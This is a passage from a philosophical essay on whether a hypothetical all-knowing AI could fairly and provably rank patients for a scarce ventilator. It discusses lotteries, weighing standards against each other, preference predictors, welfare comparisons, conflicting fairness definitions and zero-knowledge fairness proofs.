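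Under this theory, a lottery is only second best. If Ana, Ben and Carla have equal claims, the only perfectly fair option would be to give the ventilator to nobody. Broome does not recommend this, because he thinks other moral considerations can outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) applies the same idea to a choice between saving one person and saving five. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that it is right to save the five without tossing it, because the greater good overrides fairness.

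If Broome is right, a system could prove that its choice was perfectly fair and still have chosen wrongly. In the drug case, proving that the coin was fair would not justify losing two lives on average. The argument for the system therefore needs a standard that is right all things considered, not just fair in Broome's sense.

When claims differ in strength, Broome suggests a weighted lottery, which gives everyone a chance but gives stronger claims better odds. Piller reports an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save her life, another needs it to save his little finger, and a life matters a thousand times more. Hooker sees no reason to accept even a one in a thousand risk that the medicine goes to the person who would lose only a finger. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not require a lottery here, because a win for the weaker claim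 would be so unfair that simply satisfying the stronger claim would be fairer. A lottery is more plausible when one person is only slightly needier than another.

Ana, Ben and Carla all need the ventilator to stay alive, so their claims look close. But a weighted lottery still requires a choice between standards, because the odds depend on what people have a claim to. Piller notes that the young have stronger claims if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but that age makes no difference if they have a claim only to medical treatment. The lottery in the table weights people by chance of survival, which makes Ben's claim twice as strong as Ana's. Weighting by expected life-years would give Ana a 40 per cent chance of getting the ventilator, Carla 36 and Ben 24.

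Even "equal chances" can mean either equal chances of getting the ventilator or equal chances of surviving. In an equal lottery, each patient has a one in three chance of getting the ventilator, but Ben's overall chance of surviving is about 27 per cent and Ana's is about 13 per cent. Taurek wanted to give each person "an equal chance to survive". To do that here, the hospital would have to give Ana a 46 per cent chance of getting the ventilator, Carla 31 per cent and Ben 23 per cent, so that each had about an 18 per cent chance of living. Respect for equality could therefore justify either lottery.

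Lotteries also save fewer lives on average. The equal lottery saves an average of 0.6 people, a quarter fewer than the 0.8 expected from choosing Ben. Researchers call this kind of loss the price of fairness. The lottery weighted by chance of survival does little better, at about 0.64. The loss is much smaller when the options are nearly tied. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends a middle view in which numbers count, but the value of tossing a coin may outweigh that of one extra life when the choice is between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001.

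### Combining the standards

Since each standard leaves something out, the obvious response is to combine them. *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, by Cookson and Dolan, reports that the public also seems to favour a mixture. But some principles may not belong in it. Persad and colleagues distinguish insufficient principles, which omit a relevant consideration, from flawed ones, which include an irrelevant one. They exclude sickest first and first come, first served as flawed. They classify number of lives, prognosis, youth and lotteries as insufficient, so each can form part of a larger system.

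The proposed complete lives system gives priority to people who have not yet lived a complete life but could with help. It also takes account of prognosis and the number of people saved, uses lotteries between roughly equal candidates, and gives essential workers extra priority in public health emergencies. People between about 15 and 40 get the best chance. Adolescents come ahead of infants because they have received years of education and care and have formed plans that require a full life to carry out.

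Under this system Ben would rank below the two women, but it is hard to say which woman should get the ventilator. Ana is younger and could gain more years, while Carla is more likely to survive. A doctor might reasonably call them roughly equal and toss a coin, or decide that a 20-point difference in survival is too large to leave to chance. Persad and colleagues call their proposal "not an algorithm, but a framework", which leaves room for such judgements. Someone would have to put numbers on these judgements for a machine, because it needs a specification.

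People who accept the same standards can still rank patients differently, depending on how much weight they give each standard. Suppose a ranking uses only chance of survival and expected life-years, and scores each patient as a fraction of the best result on each. Ana scores 0.5 for survival and 1 for life-years, Ben scores 1 and 0.6, and Carla scores 0.75 and 0.9. If the two standards count equally, Carla comes first with an average of 0.825, even though her dependants aren't counted. If survival has less than about 29 per cent of the weight, Ana comes first, and if it has more than about 55 per cent, Ben does.

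Few people who accept both standards could explain why survival should count for 50 per cent and not 60, yet that change would give the ventilator to Ben instead of Carla. This problem is more basic than the one computer scientists have shown, that some measures of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once.

### Whether disagreement defeats the premise

A standard could be fair even if people disagree about it. The Seattle committee's critics thought its members were wrong to favour churchgoers, and they could be right however many people disagreed with them. There might likewise be one correct but undiscovered way to weigh survival against life-years. But the system needs a written specification, so a standard that nobody can identify is of little use. A superintelligent system might claim to have found the standard because it is better at ethics than we are. Ben would then have to accept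 what he disputes on the system's word.

It seems more likely that several standards are acceptable and none is uniquely correct. Das makes a related point about institutions that allocate scarce goods. Some prioritize those in greatest need, some those who will end up best off, and some those who will gain most, and none of these approaches is best in every situation. Some standards, such as ranking people by wealth, can still be clearly unfair. The second premise would then be true in a weaker form, because fair standards would exist but the hospital would have to pick one.

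This gives the losers a new complaint. If the hospital picks chance of survival, Ana can say that life-years would have been just as fair and would have saved her. The best answer is probably that the hospital had to use one standard, and that she had the same say as everyone else in choosing it. That answer works only if she did have a say, so how people choose the standard matters as well as its content.

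The timing of the vote also affects its fairness. If Ana, Ben and Carla vote after they fall ill, each has a reason to support the standard that puts them first. Healthy people who do not know what illnesses they will have can vote more impartially, unless an all-knowing system tells them. Das describes experiments in which people build computer models of their own moral views and the models then vote on a policy. Other researchers have used people's judgements to set the weights for matching kidney donors with patients. Either method could produce a specification for the system in the case.

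But an agreed procedure can still produce an unfair result. The Seattle committee was created so that the community, and not only its doctors, would make the choice. Das cites it as a warning about systems that adopt people's prejudices along with their values. A majority who expect to stay healthy could also vote for a standard under which people with disabilities nearly always lose. Persad and colleagues therefore treat a fair procedure as necessary but not sufficient. They also want the standard to be easy for the public to understand and open to debate and revision.

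People may also disagree about the procedure, and perhaps no vote would satisfy everyone. They could then draw lots to choose a standard. Suppose chance of survival, life-years and social worth each have a one in three chance of being used. Ben, Ana and Carla would then each have a one in three chance of getting the ventilator, as in an equal lottery. People who cannot agree on how to rank the patients may therefore end up choosing among them at random, and 20 more people would die for every hundred such choices.

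## Whether knowing people better than they know themselves is enough

Once a hospital has chosen a standard, by vote or by lot, it still needs the facts to apply it. The third premise is that the system has those facts. In the thought experiment, it knows people better than they know themselves, which could mean at least four abilities: predicting what will happen to people, predicting what they would choose, knowing how good their lives are for them, or comparing how good one person's life is with another's.

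Ranking patients by chance of survival or by life-years requires only predicting outcomes. If Ben might refuse the ventilator, his wishes matter too, because connecting him could override them and waste the machine. Counting the quality of the years gained, as well as their number, requires knowing how good those years would be for Ana, Ben and Carla, and comparing all three on one scale.

### Predicting what will happen to people

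A prognosis in intensive care usually predicts days or weeks ahead. Ranking people by life-years or by what they will contribute requires predictions decades ahead, and researchers who have tried to predict lives over such periods have done badly. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which 160 teams entered in 2017. The teams had survey data on more than 4,200 American families, collected over 15 years from the birth of a child. They tried to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, perseverance, and whether the household had recently suffered material hardship. The organisers scored the entries on 1,591 families whose outcomes they had held back. The best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a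 simple benchmark model.

Some families were much harder to predict than others. To learn why, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) selected 45 families for interviews, including those whose children's grades had differed most from the best model's predictions. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, attributes the difficulty to the long gap between the data and the outcome, during which many chance events go unrecorded, and to outcomes that are rare or hard to measure. It also warns that some predictions look better than they are. Scientists' h-index, which combines how much they publish and how often others cite it, seems highly predictable mainly because it accumulates, so anyone who knows this year's score already knows most of next year's.

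The challenge is now nine years old and predates today's language models. But *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) extended the approach to hundreds of life outcomes, and its models predicted those poorly too.

None of this shows what an all-knowing system could do. Some of the errors come from facts that nobody collected, which the system in the thought experiment would have. Others may come from events that are not yet determined, such as a decision that someone will make in ten years. If such events exist, even a perfect system could give only the odds. It might know that Ana's chance of survival was exactly 40 per cent, and there would be nothing more to know. The third premise could still hold, because most standards can be applied to odds.

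### Predicting what people would choose

When a patient is unconscious, doctors in many countries ask a relative or other representative, called a surrogate, to decide as the patient would have decided. Researchers test surrogates by asking people which treatments they would want in imaginary scenarios and asking their surrogates to guess the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates guessed correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate.

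A high score can also mean very little. In a study of strokes that is also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. The surrogates were right about 192 patients, or 96 per cent. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have scored 97.5 per cent. The surrogates predicted five refusals and were wrong about four of them, so a hospital that acted on their predictions would have withheld the drug from four people who wanted it.

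Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates' predictions of patients' wishes with those of a rule that uses no personal information. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. In a set of fairly easy scenarios, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. The researchers suggested refining the rule with data on how age, sex, religion and other characteristics affect people's choices. Such proposals became known as patient preference predictors.

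*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes going further. It describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A demographic predictor might show that most women like her would refuse. The personalised version would be a large language model, a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, further trained on S's emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. It might predict that S, unlike most women of her age and background, would want the feeding to continue.

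In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Marchegiani argues that this training adds nothing. If S once wrote an email about feeding tubes, her family can read it and consider when she wrote it and whether she was joking. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will rely on patterns in other people's writing while still sounding like S. Marchegiani would use AI to find the relevant messages and show them to the family word for word. That would be better than a model whose evidence the family can't see. But a person's writings may also contain many clues that are weak individually, and a good predictor might learn from them together, as a close friend does.

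The results so far are modest. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Their models predicted this better than the participants' own partners did, but the best was right only 70.6 per cent of the time. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on 50 synthetic patients they had generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 of a patient's choices between two treatments, the model predicted 20 more with 70.5 per cent accuracy. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 53 per cent after 5 examples to 64 per cent after 10, then levelled off.

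Outside medicine, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that imitate particular people. Each of these "digital twins" had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, and the researchers compared twins with humans on 164 outcomes across 19 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748. Models that had only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, not significantly different, and random answers scored 0.629. The questionnaire answers helped somewhat more in telling people apart, but the correlation between twins and humans was still only about 0.20, against 0.15 with demographics alone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires. A model can have a low average error simply because it predicts everyone is close to average.

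*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a rough test of whether a model knows people better than they know themselves, which divides the model's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. A score of 1 means that the model predicts people's answers as well as their own previous answers do. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives a score of 0.86 for models that Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys, and about 0.88 for an earlier test of the twins that Peng and colleagues used. Newer models may do better. A score above 1 is possible, and the system in the case would presumably have one.

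### Whether a prediction can stand in for consent

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what a patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors ought to follow that answer when deciding on the patient's behalf. A system that never made a mistake about what anyone would choose would settle only the factual question.

The moral claim is plausible when the patient is unconscious and nobody can ask, but much less plausible when the patient is awake. A surgeon who correctly predicts that an awake patient would agree to an operation still wrongs the patient by operating without asking. By consenting, patients reveal what they want, but they also give the surgeon a permission that the surgeon did not have before. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about political theories that appeal to agreements people would have made, arguing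 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

The difference matters most in selection for death. Suppose the system correctly predicts that A, the healthy person in Harris's lottery, would agree to die for Y and Z. If the doctors kill A without asking, they still kill someone who never agreed to die. In selection for rescue, a predicted refusal might justify passing over an unconscious patient. But the hospital would need to be very sure of the prediction, because if it were wrong, a patient who wanted treatment would die.

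Some critics of preference predictors say that a machine cannot respect patients' autonomy because it cannot appreciate their reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that if a relative accurately repeats what a patient said last week, nobody objects that the relative didn't understand the patient's reasons. This seems right, since doctors can respect a refusal they find baffling. A better objection, which they attribute to the philosopher Mainz, is that people also care how others work out their wishes. S might not want anyone to search her social media posts, even if doing so would reveal what she wants. Earp and colleagues would let people choose which sources a predictor uses, or decline to have one. That largely meets the objection, but only by asking for actual consent to the prediction.

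Patients and surrogates may want different things from these tools. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed supported the idea of using predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should control how decisions are made. Some also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. In research that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

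A person may also have no single preference to predict. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them, and 9 of them changed at least one of their stated preferences over five rounds of scenarios. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. An all-knowing system could know both what S wanted before her illness and what she would want after living with it, but that would not tell the hospital which preference to follow. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), their reply to critics, that illness can change people so much that even asking them after they recover may not reveal what they would have said before.

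A prediction can sometimes lead to real consent. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive, a written statement of treatment wishes, for the person to correct and approve while they still can. Funer and Hempeler (2026) want more investment in digital tools that help people plan their care in advance. Doctors would still have to record those wishes properly and follow them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which the orders in medical records matched patients' expressed preferences only 30.2 per cent of the time. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) adds that records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, so a predictor that learns from records will predict their wishes less accurately.

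### How good a life is for the person living it

Health economists often measure both the length and quality of life in quality-adjusted life-years. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poorer health counts as less. Suppose Carla uses a wheelchair, and people who have never used one rate a year of her life at 0.6. Her 18 expected life-years then count as 10.8, which puts her behind Ben's 12. If Carla rates a year of her own life at 0.9, they count as 16.2, and she stays ahead of him.

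People with disabilities often rate their lives higher than outsiders do, which researchers call the disability paradox. One explanation is that outsiders picture the loss of walking and forget the friendships, work and pleasures that continue. People who are ill can give harsh ratings too. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a cohort study in which most seriously ill patients thought that being incontinent, or needing care from others, was as bad as death or worse. Many people who live with these conditions would disagree. An all-knowing system could correct any mistake about what such a life is like.

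The other explanation is that people change what they value, or expect less, after they become disabled. Carla and her younger self might then disagree about the same life without either being wrong about how it feels. Some philosophers discount satisfaction that comes from lowered hopes, as when people in poverty have learned not to want what they cannot get. Carla could reasonably feel insulted if told that her life is worse than she believes. More information about her would not resolve this, because the dispute is over whether a good life depends on how it feels, on getting what she wants, or on having things such as knowledge and friendship. To overrule her, the system would need a theory on which people can be wrong about how good their own lives are.

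### Comparing one person's good with another's

Even if the system knows how good each life is for the person living it, it has to compare those lives to rank people by benefit. Economists often infer how strongly people want things from the risks they would take to get them. Suppose Ana and Ben both have severe migraines. Ana would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of immediate death for a cure, and Ben up to 30 per cent. If death counts as 0 and life without migraines as 1, life with migraines counts as 0.9 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben. These numbers place life with migraines on a separate scale for each person, between that person's own death and life without migraines. They do not show that Ana's life is worth as much to her as Ben's is to him, because setting life without migraines at 1 for both was an assumption.

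Ben's choices between risks do not fix the scale on which his values are measured. If a function *u* describes those choices, so does *au* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Multiplying all of Ben's values by ten does not change any prediction about his choices, but it makes his gains count ten times as much against Ana's. Watching more of his choices would not help, because every positive value of *a* fits them equally well. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could verify a comparison between two people's satisfactions.

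Such comparisons seem possible at least sometimes. If Ana is about to lose a leg and Ben is about to stub his toe, Ana will obviously lose more. The system could also look beyond people's choices, at how their brains produce pain and pleasure. If Ana's and Ben's brains work alike, it would be arbitrary to suppose that Ben feels everything ten times as intensely. But this assumes that similar brains have similar experiences. Comparing brains also helps less when people are very different, or if a good life consists of more than experiences. If there is a fact about who stands to gain more, an all-knowing system would know it. Otherwise, its ranking would depend on a scale that somebody had chosen.

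A hospital could openly choose to count a year of full health as 1 for everyone. That decision treats people equally and requires no knowledge of their minds. It may also be fairer than accurately comparing how much patients would enjoy their extra years, which could put a cheerful patient ahead of a depressed one for a ventilator.

### The ventilator with perfect foresight

Perfect foresight would still save lives. Ana, Ben and Carla had survival chances of 40, 80 and 60 per cent. Suppose that these figures reflect only the doctors' ignorance, that the three outcomes are independent, and that the system can predict perfectly who would survive with the ventilator. In about 95 of every hundred such choices, at least one of the three would survive if given the ventilator, and the system could always pick such a patient. That would save about 15 more people than always choosing the patient with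 the 80 per cent chance. A hospital that wanted to save the most lives would therefore have a strong reason to consult the system.

In about 30 of the hundred cases, exactly one patient would survive, and the choice would be easy. In roughly two thirds of the hundred, two or all three would survive, so chance of survival could not be used to choose between those patients. If all three would survive, Ben loses the advantage that had put him first. Ana comes first by life-years, with 50 against Carla's 30 and Ben's 15, and she has also lived the fewest years so far. Carla still has three dependants. The lottery weighted by chance of survival becomes an equal lottery. Section 5c, Germany's former triage law, would have left the three tied, because it allowed doctors to consider only short-term survival. Under such a standard, a hospital with a perfect predictor would need a tie-breaker more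 often than one that relied on its doctors' estimates.

The system could break the tie by predicting further ahead, but then someone would have to decide which parts of the future count. Suppose it predicts that a lorry will hit and kill Ana in two years. She would then rank last by life-years. The WMA's rule that triage should rest principally on health might exclude the accident, even though a disease that killed her in two years would shorten her life just as much. If the hospital warned her about the lorry, she might still live to 75, so it would have to decide whether to warn her before it could rank her.

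## What a proof of fairness can establish

Suppose the hospital has settled on a standard and the system knows every fact the standard calls for, including whether the lorry will hit Ana. The fourth premise is that someone can then prove that the system applies the standard to the facts. Part of this is easy. If the standard is expected life-years, a short program can check that nobody with fewer expected life-years ranks above somebody with more. But the system in the thought experiment offers a proof that its ranking is fair, which requires a mathematically precise definition of fairness. Researchers have proposed many definitions, and several that sound obviously right conflict with one another.

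### Three definitions of fairness

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 patients each will all die without ventilators. With ventilators, 50 patients in the first group and 20 in the second would survive. These survival rates, 50 per cent and 20 per cent, are the groups' base rates (the share of a group that has the predicted outcome). A computer model tries to select the patients who would survive.

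*Equal predictive value* means the same share of selected patients survives in each group. If 80 per cent of those selected from the first group live, 80 per cent of those selected from the second must live too. Otherwise a ventilator would do more good in one group than in the other, and doctors who noticed would have a reason to treat patients from the two groups differently even when their predictions were the same.

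*Equal error rates* means that the model makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. Patients who would survive if selected should have the same risk of being passed over in either group, and patients who would die even if selected should have the same chance of being selected.

*Similar treatment of similar people* compares individuals instead of groups. If two patients are alike in every way that matters, the system should treat them alike. But any two patients differ in thousands of ways, so someone has to set a standard for which differences matter. Ana and Ben are very different when compared by life-years, but would be identical under a rule that considered only whether they need a ventilator.

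Even with an agreed measure of similarity, a ranking with a cutoff treats some nearly identical people very differently. If the last ventilator goes to a patient with a 61 per cent chance of surviving on it, a patient with a 60 per cent chance dies without it. To avoid such jumps, a hospital could require that a small difference between two patients make only a small difference to their chances of getting a ventilator. A weighted lottery can meet that requirement.

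### Why the definitions conflict

This problem became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a score American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

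Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. In the data, which came from Broward County in Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. When base rates differ, a score with equal predictive value must have unequal error rates. Her equation, rewritten for patients, is

*w* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

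where *p* is the base rate, *v* is the share of selected patients who survive, *t* is the share of would-be survivors whom the model selects, and *w* is the share of non-survivors whom it wrongly selects. If *v* and *t* are both 80 per cent in each group, the results are as follows.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive with a ventilator | 50 | 20 |
| Would die anyway | 50 | 80 |
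| Would-be survivors selected | 40 | 16 |
| Non-survivors selected | 10 | 4 |
| Share of selected patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Share of would-be survivors selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-survivors selected | 20% | 5% |

A patient who will die anyway is four times as likely to get a ventilator in the first group as in the second. The hospital could raise the second group's rate to 20 per cent by selecting 12 more of its non-survivors, but then only half of the patients selected from that group would live. Or it could lower the first group's rate to 5 per cent while keeping the predictive value at 80 per cent, but it would have to select so few people from that group that 30 more would-be survivors would die.

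These mistakes don't matter equally. When a court wrongly rates a defendant as high-risk, that person may go to prison for longer. When a hospital wrongly selects a patient who cannot survive, that patient loses little, but the mistake harms whoever could have used the ventilator. A hospital might therefore reasonably insist on the first two equalities and accept a gap in the third. That is a moral judgement about which mistakes matter, and the hospital would have to make it before anyone could start on a proof.

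Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The first, *calibration*, requires that in each group about 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that people who would survive have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who would not survive.

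The conflict follows from algebra. Let *x* be the average score of would-be survivors and *y* the average score of everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group must equal its base rate, *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, and therefore *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p* / (1 − *p*). In the first group, *y* is 1 − *x*, while in the second it is a quarter of that. If would-be survivors average 0.7 in both groups, the others average 0.3 in the first and 0.075 in the second. Both averages can match across the groups only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means the model never makes a mistake.

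So the three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three can approximately hold only if one of these is approximately true. The result doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so a committee of doctors estimating each patient's chances would face the same conflict.

### What perfect prediction leaves unsettled

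The conflict does not arise for the all-knowing system in the case, because it makes no errors. It selects exactly the people who would survive, 50 in the first group and 20 in the second, so its predictive value and error rates are the same for both groups.

But it still selects half of one group and a fifth of the other. This violates another definition of fairness, *statistical parity*, which requires selecting the same proportion of each group. Chouldechova thinks statistical parity is hard to justify for predictions of reoffending, and it may seem no easier to justify here. With 70 ventilators, the hospital could achieve it by giving 35 to each group. Fifteen would then go to people in the second group who would die anyway, and 15 people in the first group would die for lack of one.

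The gap looks worse if past injustice caused it. Suppose the health authority closed the clinics in the second group's district twenty years ago, and its members now arrive with untreated lung disease. The system's predictions about them would be correct, because their lungs are damaged. But if the same authority uses the ranking, it gives these patients lower priority because of harm it did to them. They have a serious complaint, although it is hard to see why 15 people from the first group, who had no part in closing the clinics, should die to remedy it.

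Redress need not reduce the number of lives saved when there are more would-be survivors than ventilators. With 35 ventilators for the 70 patients who could survive, an equal lottery among those patients would give about 25 ventilators to the first group and 10 to the second. The hospital could instead give 18 to the first group and 17 to the second, and 35 patients would still live. Would-be survivors in the second group would then have an 85 per cent chance of a ventilator, against 36 per cent in the first. People could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether the second allocation is compensation or discrimination.

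### How a proof of fairness works

Cryptographers have built systems that prove a model is fair while keeping the model secret. These systems use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement about secret information is true without revealing anything else about that information. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version for companies that do not want to publish their models. A hospital might want something similar to protect the private medical records it uses to rank patients.

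First, the owner of the model publishes a *commitment*, which keeps the model secret and prevents the owner from later swapping it for a different one.

The owner then needs a measure of unfairness. One that Zhang and colleagues use is the gap in statistical parity,

Δ = |P(selected | group 0) − P(selected | group 1)|

which is the difference between the two groups' rates of selection. They also define a gap in *equal opportunity*, which compares only the people who truly have the outcome, such as the would-be survivors.

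To prove that the gap is small, Zhang and colleagues use summary information about the population, which might come from a census, instead of running the model on a set of records. Using records would require a separate proof for each prediction, and the result would hold only for those records. The summary information consists of how far apart the two groups' averages are on each characteristic and how far any individual can be from their group's average. The second figure matters because a model can treat two groups differently even when their averages are the same, for instance by selecting only people with extreme values.

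Zhang and colleagues use the model's internal numbers and this summary to derive an upper limit on the gap. The owner then proves that this limit was calculated correctly for the model in the envelope, and anyone can check the proof without opening the envelope. In principle, a person affected by a later decision could also check that the same model made it, though Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the earlier steps. Their program took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. One earlier method had needed several minutes for a model with 130 parameters.

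Such a proof shows that if the population fits the summary, the gap for this model is no larger than the limit. This could be very useful to the people being ranked, because it could rule out a hospital administrator quietly switching models or favouring one group by more than the limit.

A proof can be valid without showing that the gap is the right thing to measure. In the example above, the perfect predictor has a statistical parity gap of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so it would do badly in a proof about selection rates. Its equal opportunity gap is zero, because it selects every patient who would survive in both groups. A model that selected patients by coin toss would have no gap on either measure, but it would save far fewer people.

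A proof also can't make its inputs true. If a nurse records Ben's age as 50 instead of 60, the system can prove only that it ranked a 50-year-old correctly. Removing a sensitive fact from the inputs doesn't guarantee fairness either. Zhang and colleagues point out that bias can return through other characteristics correlated with the missing one. For example, a person's postcode may be correlated with their race.

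The security of this kind of proof also depends on the prover having realistic computing power and being unable to solve certain very hard problems. This limit matters more for a superintelligence than for a bank, and people could reasonably ask for a stronger guarantee from a system far more capable than they are. The proof in the thought experiment, which a reader can follow line by line, would avoid this problem but might expose the patients' records.

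### Predictions about the patients who get nothing

A hospital can check only some of the predictions that go into the ranking. If the system predicts that a patient will survive with a ventilator, and the patient gets one, the doctors soon learn whether the prediction was right. If the system predicts that a patient would die even with a ventilator, and the patient therefore doesn't get one, the patient dies whether the prediction was right or wrong, so the doctors can't tell which it was.

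Suppose there are 60 ventilators for the same two groups. A faulty system correctly identifies all 50 would-be survivors in the first group but only 10 of the 20 in the second, and gives those 60 people the ventilators. All 60 live and the other 140 die. A flawless system that chose any 60 of the 70 would-be survivors would produce the same numbers of survivors and deaths. Worse, an auditor who relied on the faulty system's results would conclude that only 10 people in the second group could have survived. Developers might then use those results to build the next version of the model.

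Past treatment can also distort the records from which a model learns. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to develop complications. These patients did have fewer complications, but that was because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld the treatment that had reduced their risk. Researchers noticed the problem before anyone used the model.

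Hospitals could test more of the predictions by comparing results with places that had enough ventilators for everyone, although the patients there might be different. They could also reserve a few ventilators for a lottery among patients the system expects to die even with one. If the system were right, each ventilator used this way would be kept from someone it could have saved, but if it were wrong about a group of patients, the test might save many people later.

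In the thought experiment, we can stipulate that the system's predictions are correct. People ranked by a real system would instead have to accept, as a premise of the proof, a claim about what would have happened to patients who are now dead.

### Whether there can be a single correct ranking

Another objection is that no specification could be right, however carefully written. Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. Such a function ranks all possible outcomes in a single order, so that of any two, either one is better or they are equally good.

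His argument starts from theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations that differ in size and welfare. In rough outline, one theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, begins with a population in which everyone has an excellent life, at a welfare level of 100.

1. Raise these people to 101 and add a very large number of others at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Nobody is worse off, and the new people have lives worth living, so the result seems no worse.
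2. Replace this unequal population with an equally large one in which everyone is at level 2. If enough people were at level 1, greater equality seems to make this at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is clearly better.

So an enormous population at level 3 is better than the original one at level 100. But it also seems that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. These judgements form a cycle, so no single ranking of populations is consistent with all of them.

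This theorem does not apply directly to the case, because the number of survivors is fixed and nobody has to decide how many people should exist. Eckersley thinks similar conflicts arise between almost any competing goals, including freedom, knowledge and fairness. His example is a system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests. He also notes that research on fairness was already producing its own impossibility results.

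Some philosophers reply by giving up one of the principles. They accept that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. If they are right, a single correct order may still exist, because a theorem about our intuitions can't show that all of them are true. Eckersley answers that building one of these conclusions into a system now would be irresponsible, given so much uncertainty and so little political agreement. He thinks letting a system learn its goals from human feedback may be prudent, but that this would not escape the theorems, since people's choices would contain the same conflicts.

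He prefers to let the system leave some comparisons open. One way is to use a *partial order*, in which one outcome can be better than another, equally good, or impossible to compare with it. He proves that leaving only one comparison open can't avoid a circle like the one above. The settled steps would together determine the remaining one, so at least two must be left open.

A partial order would work well for some patients. Suppose a hospital accepts both chance of survival and expected life-years as standards, and ranks one patient above another only if the first does better on both. Add a fourth patient, Dan, who has a 30 per cent chance of surviving and would then expect to live 10 more years, giving him 3 expected life-years. He comes below Ana, Ben and Carla on both standards, so the hospital can rank him last without deciding how much weight each standard deserves. Ben has the best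 chance of survival of the other three, followed by Carla and then Ana, but their order by expected life-years is the reverse, so the system would leave them unranked relative to one another.

Eckersley concedes that the greatest difficulty with his proposal is knowing how a system should act when its goals don't determine a choice. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a better option, treat the options as equally good or do more research, and he thinks none of these is ideal. If the hospital did nothing with its one ventilator, all three patients would die. A person asked to choose would face the same conflict between standards. If the hospital adopts any fallback other than doing nothing, it will end up with a procedure that gives the ventilator to someone.

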